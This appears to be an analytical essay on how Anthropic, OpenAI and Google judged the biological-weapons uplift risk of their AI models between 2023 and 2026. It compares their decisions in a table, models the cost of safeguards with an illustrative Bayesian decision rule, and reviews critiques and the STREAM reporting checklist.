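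MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's judgment on CB-2 depends mostly on exercises in which people failed to get good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice from the model. Such exercises are closer to real use than multiple-choice tests, but a poor result may reflect the users' limits rather than the model's. Anthropic acknowledged in July that even researchers with long experience of language models struggle to get the most scientific help out of them.

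## What changed between the 2023 and 2025 judgments

The table lists the main judgments in order. Words in quotation marks are the developer's own.

| Date | Model | Main evidence | Result | Decision | Developer's key phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Expert red teaming | Faster research, but many errors | Released, with no threshold yet | "an insufficient condition for proliferation" |
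| July 2023 | Claude | Expert red teaming | Occasional expert-level answers | Claude 2 released, later placed at ASL-2 | "likely small today, but growing relatively fast" |
| January 2024 | GPT-4 | Trial with 100 people | No significant uplift | No change | "at most a mild uplift" |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | Question sets and a comparison with web search | Below both warning lines | ASL-2 | "no indicators of catastrophic risk" |
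| July 2024 | Llama 3 | Planning trial | No significant uplift | Weights released | Low risk from release |
| December 2024 | o1 | Experts' comparisons of answers | Clear help to experts | Medium | "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats" |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Planning trials, red teaming, virology tasks | Uplift of 1.53 times on the later rubric | ASL-2 | "sufficiently far away from the ASL-3 capability thresholds" |
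| April 2025 | o3 | Mostly written tests | Near or above expert level on several | Below High | "on the cusp" |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Planning trial, red teaming, virology tasks | Uplift of 1.70 times | ASL-2 | "remained below the thresholds of concern" |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Planning trial, red teaming, virology tasks | Uplift of 2.53 times | ASL-3 | "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3" |
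| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Written tests and outside experts | Better than o3 at literature searches, similar on most other tasks | High | "we do not have definitive evidence" |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Experts' attack scenarios | Substantial uplift in some parts | Alert reached | Main threshold not ruled out |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Mostly written tests | About level with o3 | High | "remains on the cusp of being able to reach this capability" |

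Four changes could explain why the decisions became more cautious. The models improved, and they passed tests that might once have shown them to be harmless if they had failed. Developers began to ask whether they could rule danger out, instead of whether anyone had demonstrated it. They also finished building safeguards, which made it easier to be cautious. Because these changes overlapped, the most informative comparisons are between pairs of cases where one change was present to a different degree and the others stayed nearly constant.

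### Stronger models

Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 against the same biological threshold within three months of one another. It also had planning-trial results for all three, scored on the same rubric, and Opus 4 helped people much more than the other two did. Only Opus 4 received ASL-3 protections. The difference between the models must have been part of the reason, because a change of policy cannot explain why only one of them received the protections.

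In its September 2025 reply to sceptics, Anthropic wrote that models were "now showing clearer warning signs of contributing to biorisk". It added that within a year Claude had gone from doing worse than experts on the Virology Capabilities Test to comfortably beating them. OpenAI's move from Low to Medium in 2024 was also due in large part to better models, since o1 scored far higher than GPT-4o on questions about virology experiments.

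Capability gains do not explain OpenAI's decision about GPT-5, which was no better than o3 on most of SecureBio's tests. ChatGPT agent is a mixed case, since it was clearly better than o3 at only some kinds of work.

### Tests that could no longer clear a model

By 2025, models scored too well on most written tests for the results to rule out biological uplift, but high scores did little to show whether the models actually provided it. Ho and Berg thought this was probably part of the reason Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a model that had not literally reached the threshold.

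But developers could still clear a model that did well on written tests if they had other evidence. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low although it beat the experts' average on virology questions. Anthropic kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 although both had outscored the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had not even reached its alert threshold, although it scored about as well on that test as Deep Think, which had reached the threshold. Developers could no longer rely on the easy tests in 2025, which made their decisions harder but did not determine the outcomes.

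### From showing uplift to ruling it out

OpenAI ran trials with people in 2024 and 2025 and found no statistically significant effect in either. After the first, it described GPT-4's uplift as mild at most, but after the second, it treated ChatGPT agent as High. It had a good reason to give the later trial little weight, since the participants had used the agent with its safeguards on. But it also had no trial suggesting that the agent was dangerous without them, so it was no longer treating a lack of proof as reassuring, as it had with GPT-4.

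Anthropic had made the same change in its October 2024 policy, and without it Opus 4 could have stayed at ASL-2. But the new rule does not explain the timing, because it was already in force in February 2025, when Anthropic cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet for release under ASL-2.

Anthropic was not entirely consistent about whether the rule left it a choice. When it announced the new protections, it restated the requirement but also wrote that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", as if ASL-3 were optional. This is probably because Anthropic chose the protections before it had finished testing. Anthropic noted that evaluations take longer as models approach a threshold, so without ASL-3 it would probably have had to delay the release.

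A strict duty to rule out danger would extend beyond biology, because the CBRN-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own on the Claude 4 models and relied on analysis by the British and American AI institutes. A US government agency tested for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish those results. Sonnet 4 therefore stayed at ASL-2 without any published test results for three of the four kinds of weapon.

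### Safeguards that were ready

The difference between OpenAI's judgments of o3 and GPT-5 is the best evidence that safeguards influenced the decisions. The models were similar, but OpenAI built a full set of protections in the months between them. The same explanation fits the open-weight model gpt-oss, which OpenAI judged below High and for which it had no easy precaution to take.

Having safeguards ready also made it easier for Anthropic to protect Opus 4 before it knew whether the model required them. But their availability doesn't explain why Anthropic left the same classifiers off Sonnet 4, which it released the same day. Anthropic evidently thought the drawbacks of using them were too great for a model it considered less dangerous.

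Safeguards were also available partly because of the thresholds. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that its policy had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, including the classifiers. If the company had set no threshold in 2023, it might have had no safeguards ready to apply in 2025.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple rule shows how these changes work together. Safeguards are worth applying when

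*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, and *L* is the loss to expect from misuse if it has, allowing for the chance that nobody tries. The share of that loss that the safeguards would avert is *r*, and *c* is what they cost, including the harmless work they block. Dividing both sides by *L* × *r* gives a break-even probability of *c* / (*L* × *r*). The numbers that follow are illustrative and are not estimates for any real model.

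Suppose that *L* is 1,000 units, *r* is 0.5 and *c* is 100. The break-even probability is then 0.20, and a developer who puts *p* at 0.30 should apply the safeguards. Before doing so, it runs a trial that has a 40 per cent chance of detecting dangerous uplift if there is any (a power of 0.40) and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none. The trial finds nothing significant. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is now

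(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.21

The trial has lowered *p* by less than a third, and the developer should still apply the safeguards. The next table compares this trial with a stronger one and a much weaker one, all starting from *p* = 0.30.

| Power | Chance of a false alarm | *p* after no significant result | *p* after a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 per cent | 0.04 | 0.89 |
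| 0.40 | 5 per cent | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| 0.13 | 0.2 per cent | 0.27 | 0.97 |

The last row uses the 0.40 chance, calculated earlier, that OpenAI's corrected test of GPT-4 would detect a moderate effect. A null result from such a test should hardly change anyone's mind. Power this low is not unusual in the field, since the laboratory trial with 153 novices had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

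The decision depends on the cost of the safeguards as much as on the evidence. If the safeguards had cost 200 units while they were still unfinished, the break-even probability would have been 0.40, and the developer could have justified releasing the model without them at a *p* of 0.30. Once the cost falls to 100, the developer should apply them even at a *p* of 0.21. The lower cost makes the developer more cautious, even though the only new evidence was mildly reassuring.

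This helps explain why OpenAI treated three models with similar scores differently. Suppose *p* was 0.15 for each of them, so that full safeguards were worth 75 units. Building them from nothing for o3 might have cost 150 units, while extending existing ones to GPT-5 might have cost 20. For gpt-oss, full safeguards would have meant giving up the release, and *r* would also have been smaller, because attackers could have turned to other open models. The three decisions are consistent if OpenAI was weighing what it would have to spend or give up, but they are much harder to reconcile if High describes only what a model can do, as OpenAI's framework defines it.

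Waiting for proof of uplift, by contrast, amounts to ignoring *p* until it is close to 1, whether the burden of safeguards is large or small. That is hard to defend when the possible loss is very large and the burden is fairly small.

Under this rule, if *L* were a hundred times larger, the break-even probability would drop to 0.002, and *p* would still be twenty times too high after a null result from the strongest trial in the table. No affordable trial could then justify releasing a model without safeguards. Someone who thinks attackers are very rare, or that nearly all of them would fail in the laboratory, would choose a much smaller *L* and might reach the opposite conclusion from the same tests. Neither side can measure *L*, and much of the disagreement about the 2025 decisions is about its value.

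### Epoch AI's critique

In their critique, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still considered Anthropic "largely justified" in applying ASL-3. These conclusions are compatible because weak tests also provide little evidence that a model is safe.

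Much of Ho and Berg's criticism concerned what companies left out. They accepted that developers must keep some details private, but pointed out that others would be useless to an attacker, such as the range of possible scores on the planning trial or who had done the red teaming. Of the companies they examined, only Anthropic had clearly stated what score on a given test would worry it. They noted that OpenAI's account of biological risk was substantially shorter for o3 and o4-mini than for o1, even though the newer models were closer to High. Anthropic's account grew from several paragraphs for Claude 3 to more than ten pages for Claude 4.

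Virologists had told researchers that suitable laboratories are expensive to set up and hard to acquire unnoticed. The published tests cover this marginally at best. Ho and Berg replied that many people already have access to such laboratories. They did not expect laboratory trials to settle the matter, because a trial may overstate the danger by providing equipment an attacker would lack, or understate it if participants have less time and motivation than an attacker would.

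Claude 3 Opus had stayed below Anthropic's most conservative warning lines only 14 months before Opus 4, so Anthropic could not have claimed then that it was unable to rule danger out. This counts against the worry that a developer with poor tests can always make that claim. The harder question is how a model could return to a lower level now that the easy tests no longer work. Ho and Berg's main answer was to build harder tests.

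### Suspicions about the companies' motives

Some critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to attract attention or to get regulation that suits them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in pursuit of regulatory capture, or rules that would favour it over its competitors. He was criticising its policy work in general, not its biological tests. 1a3orn's earlier complaint about secret evidence applied more directly to the tests.

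Anthropic answered that its aim "is not alarmism", and it described biological attacks using AI as unlikely but very serious if they happened. Its conduct partly supports the claim about alarmism. Anthropic repeatedly said it did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, although a company that mainly wanted to frighten legislators would have had good reason to announce that it had.

The critics have a better case against some statements by individuals. Jared Kaplan's remark to TIME about a virus like COVID went beyond Anthropic's published results. When ChatGPT agent came out, Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that the risk was very real and that models no longer provided only what people could find by searching. OpenAI's novice trial had not shown this. But Barak also acknowledged that OpenAI could not say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm. His main point,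 which Fortune (2025) reported, was that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", and that does not depend on his stronger claims about the risk.

Ho and Berg, by contrast, suggested that companies might test or report too little to avoid delays and restrictions, and they trusted outside testers more. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers published that July, listed only Anthropic as having run a trial of whether its model helped people plan a biological attack. It listed none for OpenAI or Meta, evidently because their published trials concerned older models.

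Selective testing is another way to make a model look safe. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites a warning from Bowen and colleagues about companies that report results only for models with safeguards already applied. OpenAI's trial with novices had this weakness, although OpenAI also published many results for the helpful-only version of the agent.

Anthropic and OpenAI did give their models the more burdensome rating, but they did so when they had safeguards to go with it. By then a High rating was less of a burden and could even bring praise. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran, a consultant to the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, commended OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and called this a model for other developers. Teran also asked how well the protections would stand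 up to jailbreaks and how OpenAI would vet legitimate researchers.

The two suspicions may therefore apply at different times, since a developer has much less reason to rate its model low once it has safeguards. OpenAI's record with o3 and GPT-5 fits this pattern, but a company that honestly weighed costs against risks could have produced the same record. Outsiders would need to see more of OpenAI's reasoning to tell which explanation is right.

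### A standard for reporting the tests

To help developers show more of that reasoning, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a checklist of what a developer should report about its chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and included a three-page template to make the checklist easier to follow under commercial deadlines. Clinical medicine adopted similar reporting rules for its trials.

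Many of the items are basic, such as the number of questions, how graders scored the answers, which version of the model was tested, whether its safeguards were on, and how human experts scored. Others bear directly on the decisions of 2025. According to McCaslin and colleagues, a developer should state what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out. It should also say what evidence would disprove its overall conclusion, whether it set those conditions in advance, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. When a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer should show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

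On these items, Anthropic's report on Opus 4 was fairly good for individual tests and weaker for the overall judgment. It gave cutoffs for ruling the model in or out on the virology tasks. Anthropic also said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it did not specify what result would lead to that conclusion. OpenAI published no score that would have put ChatGPT agent above or below the High threshold.

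STREAM would not have solved every problem with these reports. Its first version covers benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks, and has only preliminary guidance on trials with people, so its main checklist would not cover the unexplained ± figures in Anthropic's planning trial. McCaslin and colleagues also say they are judging how well developers report their tests, not whether the tests are any good, so a developer could satisfy every item and still have learned little about uplift. Two of the eight authors work at SecureBio, which wrote many of the tests in question, so they have useful experience but also an interest in how people judge such tests.

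### Anthropic's own assessment in February 2026

When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, it reviewed what the thresholds had achieved since 2023. It had hoped they would force the company to build safeguards, encourage competitors to do the same, and lead companies and governments to agree on when a danger had arrived. Anthropic judged that the first two hopes had largely come true. It had put the ASL-3 protections in place "at reasonable costs", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy.

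The third hope mostly failed. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to argue strongly that it was high. The large laboratory trial did not resolve this, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

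Anthropic could act on this uncertainty itself, but it acknowledged that the uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. The decision rule suggests that this is because a company may be willing to pay for its own safeguards on a one-in-five chance that they are needed, while a government will usually want better evidence before imposing costs on every developer. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth over safety.

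Anthropic had a stake in this assessment. It was explaining why it would now separate what it planned to do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and why many of its safety plans would be public goals instead of firm commitments. Ambiguous thresholds gave it a convenient reason for that change. The admission still has some weight because it weakens the company's own argument for regulation.

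Anthropic relied less on thresholds and instead promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts would review in some circumstances. It also warned that one company might be unable to put in place the safeguards for more dangerous models alone, and cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".
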